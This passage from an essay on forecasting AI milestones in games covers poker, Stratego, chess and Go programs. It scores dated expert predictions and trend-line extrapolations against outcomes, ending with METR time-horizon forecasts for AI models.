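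The contest did not reveal the problem because all the leading programs shared it. Each one solved a smaller version of the game, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, and a rival built the same way could not exploit the resulting errors. Removing only the grouping of hands did not help much. A program that kept every hand distinct but allowed only four actions beat the tester by 536 mbb when the tester used the same four. When the tester could choose among 56 bets, the tester won by 2,403 mbb.

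Lisý and Bowling concluded that approaching perfect play would take "a substantial paradigm shift". A forecaster could also have extended the trend in their measure. The lowest figures on their widest test were 5,062 mbb for a 2013 program, 4,675 for one from 2014 and 3,302 for one from 2016. In late 2020, a straight line through these figures falls to the level of always folding.

However, exploitability overstated how hard it was to beat people. Professionals won only 92 mbb per hand from Claudico, a program of the same general design, because they could not see its strategy and had to infer its weaknesses from play. In limit hold'em, too, a program that the Alberta group entered in 2009 was far more exploitable than its 2008 entry (441 against 267 mbb per hand) but lost slightly less per hand to the nearly perfect 2015 strategy.

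### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Claudico's worst mistakes came from bets that its simplified game did not include. When an opponent made one, the program treated it as one of the two nearest sizes it knew, choosing between them at random. For a bet of x between known sizes A and B, all as fractions of the pot, the probability of choosing A was

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

If an opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest known options are no bet and a quarter of the pot, then x is 0.2 and the formula gives 1/6, so Claudico would act as though the opponent had not bet one time in six. In one hand, these errors led it to act as though it had put in about 7,000 chips when it had put in nearly 10,000, and it folded a hand it should have played.

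Claudico avoided this on the last betting round, where it computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand using the actual pot size. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its play. The technique was public by 2015, when Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* showed that it can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games.

Solving part of a game separately can produce a strategy that is easy to exploit, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the first player chooses at random and the second then chooses without seeing the result. If a solver works out the second player's strategy separately, every choice breaks even against a random opponent, so it might settle on always playing rock, which a real opponent would soon exploit. A poker program runs the same risk when it solves the end of a hand on fixed assumptions about how the opponent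 got there. In 2013, Burch and colleagues removed this risk by using summary information about the original strategy to ensure that the new one is never more exploitable. But they told Ganzfried that this safe method performed worse in practice than the unsafe one, so a forecaster had little reason to expect a large improvement from it.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Libratus*, describe a program with three parts:

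- Before the match, it computes a strategy for a simplified game, as Claudico did.
- During a hand, it repeatedly solves the remaining part in finer detail. If the opponent makes a bet outside the simplified game, it solves a new subgame that contains that exact bet.
- Over the course of the match, it adds to the original strategy.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), by Brown and Sandholm, gave the details of the second part, nested subgame solving, in May, after the match. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, calls it the key breakthrough behind Libratus and notes that DeepStack's team independently reached a similar method. DeepStack solved again at every decision. Lisý and Bowling's tester, which had won thousands of mbb per hand from the contest programs, lost to DeepStack by more than 350.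 That two groups arrived at the idea within months of each other suggests that the forecasts for 2019 and later would have been too late even without Libratus.

Libratus also used more computing power than Claudico. Card Player reports that Libratus's strategy took about 15 million core hours at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose Bridges computer also worked on the strategy each night and helped with live play. Claudico had used 961 cores for "several months", which is 2 to 4 million core hours if that means three to six months, so Libratus used roughly four to seven times as much. Nobody has published a measure of how much that increase alone improved play, but Lisý and Bowling's results suggest that a larger version of the old design would still have had the same flaws.

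### The betting odds against Libratus

Before the match, Carnegie Mellon University reported odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus on international betting sites. These odds imply a 17% to 20% chance of winning, or slightly less after allowing for the bookmakers' margin.

Extending the record available at the time leads to almost the same estimate. At 12 to 24 mbb a year, 20 months of progress would have cut Claudico's deficit of 92 mbb to between about 50 and 70. The uncertainty in Claudico's result and the luck expected over 120,000 hands combine to a standard error of about 65 mbb. Libratus therefore had a 14% to 22% chance of finishing ahead, so the bettors were in effect extending the trend.

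The calculation gave Libratus a one-in-five chance of winning, so the win itself was not very surprising, but its size was. Libratus finished about 200 mbb per hand above the prediction, or around three standard errors. A forecaster who had given only the chance of a win would have seemed unlucky, but a predicted range for the margin would have shown that the model was wrong.

Earlier games were a better guide than the contest results. Polaris lost in 2007 and won in 2008, and Deep Blue lost in 1996 and won in 1997. From these two cases, a forecaster might have given Libratus about even odds, though both cases are well known partly because of the rematches.

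The early results of the match were inconclusive. Libratus was ahead on the second day (Darrow, 2017, *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning*) and led by $459,154 in chips after 49,240 hands (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). That is 93 mbb per hand, compared with 185 over the rest of the match. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, said the program improved every day, which fits its overnight computing. But the standard error on the difference between the two rates is more than 80 mbb, so luck could also explain the increase.

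### Hidden-information games since 2025

The poker methods depend on tracking every hand the opponent might hold. That is practical with 1,326 possible hands, but not in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe a multi-year industrial project that spent millions of dollars on computing for Stratego and still did not produce an AI as strong as the best humans.

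Their own program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, in a 20-game series in 2025. It won 15 games, drew four and lost one, and this score of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Niemeijer had three weeks to adapt to the program, which could not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at that year's world championship.

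Ataraxos uses one neural network, trained by self-play, to choose moves and evaluate positions, and another to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples some likely arrangements of those pieces instead of listing every possible one, plays out its options in each, and adjusts its choice towards those that do better. Versions of the same design beat top players at Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, and set new records for programs at the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu.

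The successful Stratego program cost a few thousand dollars to train, a tiny fraction of what the earlier project had spent. A forecast based on computing budgets would therefore have been wrong. In poker and Go, by contrast, the winning program had used far more computing than the programs before it.

In June 2026, Straka, Lisý and Schmid reported the same kind of result in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Lisý had helped expose the flaws of the 2016 poker programs, and Schmid had helped build DeepStack. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it ranked first on the public ladder every week for two months.

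## What experts predicted, and why some were wrong

Extending a trend is useful only if it predicts better than people who know the game. The dated forecasts below are more mixed than the usual account, in which experts did badly, mostly by overestimating how far machines had to go. Checkers is omitted because Tinsley's illness left no clear event to score forecasts against.

The chess ratios use Deep Blue's match win in May 1997 as the end date, with two exceptions. John McCarthy's 1968 forecast was about beating David Levy, which a program did in a match at the end of 1989. Kasparov's was about beating any grandmaster, which Deep Thought did in a major tournament in November 1988. The Go ratios use AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, and the poker ratio uses Pluribus in 2019. A forecast that gives only a year counts as the middle of that year. "Within ten years" counts as ten, which is a little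 harsh because ten years is the limit and the forecaster may have expected the event sooner.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Lead-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | | | |
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | Computer champion within 10 years | 3.9 |
| August 1968 | John McCarthy | Program beats Levy within 10 years | 2.1 |
| November 1981 | Ken Thompson | 25 to 30 years | 0.5 to 0.6 |
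| October 1982 | Monroe Newborn | Within 5 years | 2.9 |
| October 1982 | Michael Valvo | 10 years | 1.5 |
| October 1982 | Dan and Kathe Spracklen | 15 years | 1.0 |
| October 1982 | Commonest view at the same tournament | About 2000 | 0.8 |
| 1984 | Conference panel | No agreement that it would ever happen | None |
| January 1988 | Garry Kasparov | No grandmaster loses before 2000 | 0.07 at most |
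| February 1989 | Hans Berliner | Within 3 years | 2.7 |
| May 1989 | Edmonton survey, median | About 2000 | 0.7 |
| May 1989 | Edmonton survey, mean | 2005 | 0.49 |
| June 1989 | John McCarthy | Within 10 years | 0.8 |
| August 1991 | Tony Marsland | Within 25 years | 0.2 |
| March 1993 | Robert Hyatt | 2010 to 2020 | 0.2 |
| 1993 | Alejandro López-Ortiz | By 2022 | 0.1 |
| **Go** | | | |
| July 1997 | Piet Hut | Perhaps 100 years | 0.2 |
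| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Perhaps 10 years | 0.2 |
| January 2015 | Michael Bowling | 5 years at most | 0.2 |
| **Poker** | | | |
| Mid-2016 | Survey of AI researchers, median | 3.6 years | 0.9 |

Of the 19 forecasts with a ratio, seven pass, four fail because the event came much later than forecast, and eight fail because it came much sooner. The list is not a random sample, so the exact counts mean little. People who had built game-playing programs made both kinds of error. Newborn and Berliner predicted dates that were too early, and Hyatt and Coulom predicted dates that were too late.

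### Chess forecasts up to 1989

Simon and Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, made the most frequently quoted forecast. They expected it to come true within ten years, but it took 39. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, reprints it along with three others they made for the same period.

After losing a casual game to Levy at a party in August 1968, McCarthy bet that a program would beat Levy within ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy staked £500, more than half his annual salary, and other researchers joined in until the total reached £1,250. One of them, Seymour Papert, would have preferred to bet on five years. Levy won the bet in 1978 with a 3.5–1.5 victory over the program Chess 4.7. He lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989, the score he had predicted.

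McCarthy's target was very ambitious. Levy's American rating was about 2510 in 1978, and the best program of the late 1960s was rated about 1500. Programs would have had to gain roughly 100 points a year to catch him, and they gained about half that.

Levy recalls that McCarthy didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program and the strong ones relied on brute force. In June 1989 McCarthy made another ten-year forecast, this time about the world champion. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) thought it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would be enough. The forecast came true with time to spare. It extended two things that were already improving, whereas his 1968 forecast had depended on methods that nobody had yet invented.

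At the 1982 North American Computer Chess Championship, forecasts of when a computer would beat the best human ranged from five years to never. The Spracklens, who wrote the home-computer program Sargon, said 15 years and were off by five months. Two years later, a panel at another computing conference disagreed about whether it would ever happen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

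By the end of 1988, the question was largely when a computer would beat the world chess champion, rather than whether one would. Marsland's *Workshop report on "New Technologies for Chess"* describes a discussion that reached no consensus but left a sense of inevitability. Hsu based his argument there on search speed. Belle had become a master at 160,000 positions a second, and Deep Thought had reached grandmaster standard at 700,000. He was convinced a single chip could search three million, and he asked how much more it could take to beat the champion.

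The best evidence is a survey at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, which asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would beat the world champion. Levy and Newborn published the answers in a 1991 book, and Phelps and Whitley repeat them. Hsu said 1994, Larry Kaufman 1995, Hyatt 2000 and Levy 2014, and one person said never. The mean was 2005, excluding answers without a date. The median seemed to be 2000, according to Whitley, which was three years later than the actual win in 1997. Levy's 1986 trend line reached the champion's level in 1994, three years too early.

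The question was flawed because it did not say whether one game was enough. Hyatt, who took part, assumed it meant a match. Marsland was more precise in 1991, but he specified a 12-game match, and no reigning champion has played a machine in a match that long. His forecast scores badly because it is judged by an event slightly easier than the one he had in mind.

### Groups and individuals

The three group answers in the table that name a typical date (the most common view in 1982 and the medians of 1989 and 2016) all pass, with ratios between 0.7 and 0.9. Individual answers from the same occasions ranged from several years too early to "never". Most of the accuracy seems to come from taking the middle of many guesses. The 1989 mean was less accurate than the median because a few very late answers, such as Levy's, made it later.

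A group's median prediction isn't always accurate, though. In the 1993 Usenet thread where Whitley posted the survey, seven people predicted when a machine would play at champion level or win a match. Their answers were early 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2010 to 2020, 2020 and never. The median, 2008, has a ratio of 0.3. The group was small and self-selected, but its members could see the 1989 answers, and their median was still eight years later than the 1989 median.

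Forecasts also got worse just before Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue. On 10 May 1997, the day before the final game, the Columbia University computer scientist Joseph Traub wrote that people had looked at the improvement in chess programs and predicted a machine champion by the late 1990s. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that most experts nevertheless expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, and that most of the computer chess community did not yet expect a machine to win.

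### Go and poker

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, told The New York Times in July 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. This was a fair description of Go programs in 1997, but it didn't show how fast they were improving.

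Coulom's forecast is harder to dismiss, because he wrote Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest Go programs of the time. He told Wired in May 2014 that a program would need perhaps ten years to win without a handicap, and added that he did not like making predictions. For two years, the best programs had needed a four-stone handicap against professionals. Bostrom also predicted about ten years in 2014.

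Bowling, whose group solved limit hold'em, told a fellow researcher at a conference in January 2015 that AI would win at Go within five years, and AlphaGo did so in little more than one. The table's ratio of 0.2 makes his forecast look worse than it was because it treats his upper limit as a best guess. Nobody seems to have surveyed Go experts systematically before the match, so the claim that they expected another decade rests on a few remarks like Coulom's.

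After DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, forecasters could give odds on a particular match. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance against Lee Sedol, and Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Both had been fairly stable since early February. On a question that covered only 2016, forecasts seem to have risen from about 20% to about 90% on the news of the Fan Hui result.

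Five years after the match, Yudkowsky remembered superforecasters, people selected for their past accuracy, giving AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee. When others cited the 65% figure from Metaculus, he replied that it came from everybody on the site and that he had meant the selected group. He said he might be misremembering one of the comments he had in mind. More than 80% of the forecasters on Metaculus had given AlphaGo better odds than 20%.

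Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but lost 1–4. His prediction was almost exactly what the October ratings implied, which was an expected score of 90%, or 4.5 games out of five. Those ratings implied about a 1% chance that the program would win the match. The crowd's 65% was much better, presumably because the crowd allowed for five months of improvement at a company that had just asked for the match.

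The poker forecast comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in mid-2016 among researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their median forecast for when a program would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 3.6 years. The main event is a no-limit tournament at full tables, and no program has entered it. The nearest match is Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables three years after the survey. Scored against Libratus, which played only one opponent at a time, the forecast has a ratio of 0.2.

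### Experts compared with trend lines

The table sets the experts' dates beside naive extrapolations from about the same time.

| Game and date | Experts | Trend line | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, early 1980s | About 2000 | 2000 | 1997 |
| Chess, 1989–1990 | 2000 (median) | 1999 | 1997 |
| Go, 1997 | 2097 (Hut) | 2011 | 2016 |
| Go, 2014 | 2024 (Coulom) | 2018 or 2019 | 2016 |

The 2011 date uses only what was known in July 1997. In the Ing Foundation's handicap matches, programs were 19.5 stones weaker than the top professionals in 1991 and 15.5 stones weaker in 1995. At that rate of one stone a year, the gap would close in 2011, and the ratio is 1.3. Two data points are weak evidence for a trend, but this estimate missed by five years, while Hut's missed by 81.

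In chess, the experts' predictions and the date given by extending the trend line are within a year of each other. The two forecasts were not independent, because some of the experts were extending trends themselves. Levy had published his graph three years before the Edmonton survey, and Hsu was reasoning from search speed. Someone who extended the line in 1989 instead of trusting the experts would have gained almost no accuracy.

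In Go, the trend line did much better than Coulom and Hut, but they are only two people, and the median forecast from a survey of 43 Go programmers might have been close to the line. The scattered handicap results may also have been harder to use than official chess ratings.

Levy's bet could also have been used to extend the trend. Deep Thought beat him at the end of 1989. His international rating had peaked at about 2365, 435 points below Kasparov's 2800. At 50 points a year, a program that had just caught up with Levy would reach Kasparov's level in 1998. In Edmonton, six months before he lost, Levy had predicted 2014.

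### Famous quotations as a sample

People repeat forecasts that turned out to be badly wrong, so a collection of well-known ones overstates how wrong experts were. One famous example is Kasparov's "No way," his answer when asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. The Scientific American article by Deep Thought's builders opens with this answer, then reports that the machine beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Kasparov's answer was not about his own chances, but he did make a prediction about those the following year. In a 1989 interview, translated in Winter's *Chess and Computers*, he said "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!"

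Winter's archive also holds some rarely quoted forecasts from 1963, when three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh thought that scientists would have a machine able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, or around 1998. David Bronstein expected separate championships for people and machines, and the first world computer championship took place in 1974. Only Vasily Smyslov made a forecast that would appear on a list of famous errors. He compared chess with music and thought that no machine could outplay a man.

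Other old forecasts look worse when quoted without their qualifications. Two American authors wrote in 1963 that humans would probably keep the chess title "for centuries to come" unless a fantastically fast electronic brain arrived. Deep Blue, which searched 200 million positions a second, was probably the kind of machine they had in mind. Bobby Fischer, asked in 1968, thought a computer could eventually become champion, since that couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the moon.

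Still, Hyatt, López-Ortiz, Hut and Coulom all predicted that the victories would come at least eight years later than they did, and several of them recorded enough of their reasoning to show where it went wrong.

### Arguing from one weakness

In 1989 Hyatt, whose program Cray Blitz had been world computer chess champion, predicted the year 2000. In March 1993 he moved the date to 2010–2020 because of a problem he had been puzzling over for a couple of years, the isolated passed pawn. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn left that can stop it, and an isolated one has no friendly pawn on the neighbouring files to protect it. Such a pawn wins some games and is lost in others. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not search far enough ahead to cover the moves in which both sides rearranged their pieces around the pawn. Two weeks before he revised his date, the program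 had become so tied up defending one that it was lucky to draw.

The weakness was real, and Deep Blue lost a game because of something close to it. Schaeffer and Plaat write that in the first game of the 1997 match, Kasparov gave up material to reach the kind of position computers misjudge, and his passed pawns eventually won the game. Deep Blue still won the match. A program can misjudge a whole class of positions and win a match if it plays the others well enough.

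Hyatt may also have underestimated how soon somebody would work on the weakness. At a 1991 conference panel, published as Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991), in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*, Hsu proposed telling Deep Thought only that isolated pawns matter, for example, and using statistics from grandmaster games to determine how much. Human experts had tried several times to improve the program's evaluation function and had sometimes made it worse.

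Schaeffer, on the same panel, argued much as Hyatt did. He expected current methods to fall short of the champion "for a long time to come" because it was still easy to set up positions that a program did not understand at all, even at a thousand times the speed. Six years later Deep Blue beat the champion at about 270 times Deep Thought's speed. Schaeffer's forecast was wrong, but part of his reasoning was sound, since he had called for better ways of adding chess knowledge and the 1997 machine had far more of it.

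Ken Thompson may have made the same mistake earlier. A November 1981 message in *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) reports his view that brute force might have hit a brick wall, and his forecast that matching the champion would take 25 to 30 years. Programs then searched seven or eight plies, and he later said that 12 or 13 would match the champion. If each extra ply took six times the work and speed doubled every 18 months, programs would reach that depth between 1997 and 2005, sooner than he forecast. His own experiment the following year showed no sign of such a limit.

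This explanation has the best evidence, because Hyatt gave the argument and the changed date in the same message. It also fits a common pattern in these games, in which experts can describe the current obstacle in detail but not the improvement that will overcome it.

### Overrating human players

Alejandro López-Ortiz, then at the University of Waterloo, made the latest dated chess forecast in the table in *Computer Chess: Past to Present* (1993). His forecasts about the machine were very accurate. He expected no new match with Kasparov before late 1995, and it took place in February 1996. He expected the machine to play at the level of the world's top three by 1998, and in 1997 Levy placed Deep Blue in the top four.

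He was wrong about what would happen after that. He allowed until 2022 for a machine among the top three to beat the champion, partly because human players would improve too. But in the 1990s the third-best player was at most about 100 rating points behind Kasparov, and programs were gaining roughly 50 points a year, so they could close that gap in about two years. Kasparov's rating rose only from 2800 in 1990 to 2820 before the 1997 match, about three points a year.

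After the match, López-Ortiz explained what he had got wrong. He had concluded from books of annotated games that grandmasters rarely blundered and that their mistakes were deep. Computer analysis then showed that many of these mistakes were much simpler than he had thought.

According to Winter, Smyslov made the same discovery in 2004, when he went back to a game he had counted among his best and found "one mistake after another" with a computer's help. In the 1997 match, Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and in the sixth he played a well-known opening blunder on his seventh move.

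López-Ortiz's own account establishes why his forecast was wrong. Other experts plausibly overrated the champion for the same reason, since everyone read the same books, but no one else in the table has said so.

### Reacting to earlier optimism

By 1990 anyone forecasting computer chess knew that earlier forecasts had failed. López-Ortiz listed the ten-year predictions that had expired in 1968, 1978 and 1988, and quoted a colleague's joke that 40 years of research had only cut the forecast from the next decade to the next three years. Rocks reported Berliner's three-year forecast in *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a Christchurch newspaper article that mistakenly put Berliner, whose machine was Hitech, in charge of Deep Thought. Rocks called the programmers' past predictions wildly optimistic, but added that writers who said "never" had also been wrong.

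The suspicion was justified in Berliner's case. But three failed ten-year forecasts are poor evidence about the next one when programs had been gaining 40 or 50 rating points a year throughout. By 1989 they had closed about three-quarters of the rating gap between MacHack-6 and Kasparov.

Levy's forecasts swung the most. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints a 1979 interview with him and reports that a few years earlier he had called an electronic world champion the stuff of science fiction. By 1979 he was certain one would come. His 1986 graph gave a date of 1994, but in 1989 he predicted 2014. His scepticism had won him two bets by then, so he had good reason to trust it.

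Nobody in the table says they added years because earlier forecasts had been too early, so this explanation is only plausible. For the field as a whole, the evidence is against it. The most common forecast in 1982 and the median forecast in 1989 were both about 2000, so the typical forecast had not moved later after seven more years without a machine champion, including the failure of Newborn's five-year forecast.

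### Expecting the champion to adapt

In 1996 Kasparov lost the first game to the machine, then adapted to it and won the match. Schaeffer and Plaat report a consensus that his advantage would only have grown if that match had continued, and they say that this convinced most experts to back him in 1997. Levy had adapted in a similar way in 1978 and 1984, playing slow moves that looked purposeless because their point lay beyond the program's search.

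The experts did not account for the other side's preparation. Kasparov wrote afterwards that he had followed the accepted strategy against computers, avoiding early confrontation and trying to outmanoeuvre the machine, and that it worked only in the first game. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had commented on the match, said he had expected Kasparov to win easily and thought him poorly prepared. In the same paper, 39 years after his own forecast, Simon calculated with Toshinori Munakata that doubling the machine's speed had added only a fraction of a ply of search depth, and credited most of the improvement to new chess knowledge.

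This explanation has good support, but the mistake it explains was small. The forecast that Kasparov would score four points out of six repeated his 1996 result, and he scored 2.5 in the rematch. If he was strong enough to average two-thirds of the points, and half the games were draws, 2.5 is about two standard errors below his expected score, and Deep Blue would have won such a match about one time in 20. The experts were overconfident about one match, which is little evidence about the reliability of forecasts made ten years ahead.

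### Leaving out new money and teams

López-Ortiz said he was also wrong because he had not allowed for design teams trying much harder as they got close to beating the champion. IBM did increase its effort, and from August 1996 it employed a grandmaster full-time to test and improve the machine's chess knowledge.

For Go the explanation is attractive but less certain. Coulom's answer to Wired would make sense if he was thinking of programs written by one or two people, but he did not describe his reasoning. Google had bought DeepMind four months earlier, but he could not have accounted for a project that DeepMind kept private. The game-AI specialists who met around the start of 2015 did discuss what a large company's effort could do.

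Knowing about the funding did not guarantee a more accurate forecast. The Deep Blue team knew more about IBM's plans than anyone, yet predicted that a win might come in 1992, five years too early. Insiders tended to assume that a new effort would stay on schedule, while outsiders tended to leave it out of their forecasts.

A forecaster can still expect funding to arrive as programs get close to beating the champion, because the publicity becomes worth paying for. The Computer History Museum dates IBM's interest to 1989, after machines had started beating grandmasters. Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM valued the free publicity at more than $250 million for the 1996 match and $500 million for the 1997 match, which had a prize fund of $1.1 million.

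## Whether the method works on cases not chosen for their success

Computers won all four of the games examined so far, so a forecast that they would win could only be wrong about the date. A fairer test uses a list of cases that somebody drew up before knowing the outcomes. Such a list also includes games where programs fell short of expectations and prizes that nobody won.

### Fifteen games forecast in 1990

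In 1990 Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg, computer scientists in the Netherlands, predicted how well programs would play 15 games in the year 2000. Allis (1994) reprints and reviews the predictions in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*. They used five levels: amateur, grandmaster, world champion, over champion and solved. "World champion" meant about as strong as the human champion, judged by ratings or a close match over many games. "Over champion" meant clearly stronger, and "solved" meant that somebody had worked out perfect play.

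| Game | Predicted for 2000 | What happened | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-four | Solved | Solved in 1988 | Already true |
| Qubic | Solved | Solved in 1980 | Already true |
| Nine men's morris | Solved | Solved by 1994 | Right |
| Go-moku | Solved | Solved by 1994 | Right |
| Awari | Solved | Solved in 2002 | Wrong |
| Checkers | Over champion | Chinook clearly ahead of every living player | Right |
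| Othello | Over champion | Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997 | Right |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Maven beat a leading North American player 9–5 in 1998 | Right |
| Backgammon | Over champion | TD-Gammon narrowly lost to the world champion in 1998 | Wrong |
| Chess | World champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Right |
| Bridge | Grandmaster | Strong card play, weak bidding | Wrong |
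| Go | Amateur | Amateur, below 1 dan | Right |

The University of Alberta's *Solved Games* lists the dates when the games were solved. The predictions for connect-four and qubic (three-dimensional noughts and crosses) don't count as forecasts, because researchers had solved both games before 1990, although the forecasters knew only about the connect-four solution. Of the other ten predictions in the table, seven were right and three were wrong.

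The table leaves out renju, draughts and Chinese chess, for which the results are less clear. The renju prediction was a compromise between two versions of the game, one of which Allis expected to be solvable. In draughts, the best program ranked about 40th in the world in 1994, and it is uncertain how close programs were to the champion by 2000.

All three wrong predictions were too optimistic, whereas most of the failed expert forecasts for chess and Go were too pessimistic. None was wrong by very much. Awari took two years longer than predicted. TD-Gammon lost by only eight points over 100 games, so it was about level with the champion. In bridge, the program GIB came 12th out of 35 in a 1998 contest of card play against some of the world's best players, but it bid poorly.

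Two of the correct predictions were easy. An Othello program had won a game against the reigning champion in 1980. Go programs already played at amateur level in 1990, and the forecasters correctly expected them to stay below dan level for ten years.

The list mostly tests expert judgement, since Allis explains each game's prospects by its size and the techniques available. Few of the games had a record that could be extended. Chess did, and the line through all four ratings known in 1990 reaches Kasparov's level in spring 1999, which agrees with the experts' forecasts. In backgammon, the best-known result was misleading. Around 1980 a program beat the world champion by seven points to one in a five-game match, but its author, Hans Berliner, later analysed the games and concluded that the champion had played better. A forecaster who trusted the score would have concluded that programs overtook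 the best humans in 1980, almost two decades before a stronger program narrowly lost a 100-game match.

Allis's 1994 revisions were mixed. He correctly thought the bridge forecast was somewhat too optimistic. But he said it was unclear whether the chess champion would lose within the next decade, and Kasparov lost less than three years later.

### The Ing prize

The Ing Foundation's top prize, for a program that could win an even Go match, expired unclaimed in 2000. A good trend line should have shown in advance that no program would win the prize by then.

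The foundation's handicap results for 1991, 1995 and 1997 lie exactly on the line described earlier, which falls one stone a year and reaches zero in 2011. The line is still 10.5 stones above zero in late 2000, so a forecaster using it in 1997 would have correctly predicted that nobody would win the prize.

The same line does worse on the smaller prizes. A program able to win at a nine-stone handicap would have been 11.5 stones short, a level the line reaches in 1999, but the program Wulu lost at that handicap in 2000. The top prize was so far out of reach that almost any slope would have given the right answer. The nine-stone prize was a harder test of the slope, and the line's prediction was wrong even though it fit the earlier results perfectly.

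### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

In January 2017 Miles Brundage, who took part in the dispute over AlphaGo, published a list of AI forecasts, each with a probability. His *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage 2018) counts seven as true and four as false. It leaves out one that depended on another forecast and one that ran to the end of 2018.

Brundage scored his forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. His score was 0.22, or 0.21 without the dependent forecast that he had said he would leave out but accidentally included.

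Three of the forecasts came from extending a graph. They concerned the scores of learning programs on several dozen Atari video games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional game tester is 100%. Brundage had plotted the best median and mean scores to date, drawn both straight and exponential lines through them, and used the results to set a range:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Best result |
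|---|---|---|
| Median score of 300–500% | 80% | 434% |
| Median score of 400–500% | 60% | 434% |
| Mean score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Above 1,500% |

All three forecasts came true, for a Brier score of 0.12. Brundage's other eight scored 0.245, about what he would have gotten by giving each a 50% chance. All four of his failed forecasts overestimated progress. For example, he expected speech recognition to be essentially solved, partly because he trusted an optimistic specialist.

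Whether the Atari forecasts succeeded depends on how much computing power the systems are allowed. The 434% came from Ape-X, which used far more computing than earlier systems. The best median score with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped Brundage judge the results, thought that none of the three forecasts held at equal computing power. If all three count as false, their Brier score becomes 0.45, much worse than if each had been given a 50% probability.

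Scoring Brundage's forecasts as true is reasonable because his wording did not restrict computing power. His graph forecast the best result anyone would achieve, including results that came from using more hardware. AlphaGo's use of more hardware raised the same problem in Go.

An earlier forecast of his gives the method a little more support. In May 2016 he used the same graph to predict a median of 190–250% by the end of that year, and two new systems scored near the bottom and top of that range. But these forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and a range that covers both linear and exponential growth is easier to hit than a single date.

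### Time horizons since March 2025

METR's time horizons allow a test over a longer period. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks are mostly software work. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about one hour. METR's paper that month reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months most recently.

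Twenty months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks. A one-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would have reached 7 hours by then, and one that doubled every four months would have reached 32. The table also shows forecasts from November 2025, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

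| Start | Doubling time | Implied for November 2026 | Date the line reaches 27 hours | Lead-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, 1 hour | 7 months | 7 hours | December 2027 | 0.60 |
| March 2025, 1 hour | 4 months | 32 hours | October 2026 | 1.05 |
| November 2025, 5 hours | 7 months | 16 hours | April 2027 | 0.70 |
| November 2025, 5 hours | 4 months | 40 hours | September 2026 | 1.2 |

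All four forecasts pass the lead-time test. But the first is off by a factor of almost four in task length, which matters to anyone deciding what work a model could take over. When a quantity doubles every few months, a modest error in the date means a large error in the level, so a tester should report both errors.

The two forecasts of March 2025 differ almost entirely because they use different time windows. Using the longest series, as the rule requires, gives the slower rate, which was wrong. But choosing the faster rate now because it fits would be the hindsight error the rule is meant to prevent. In March 2025 the evidence for the faster rate was thin, as METR acknowledged.

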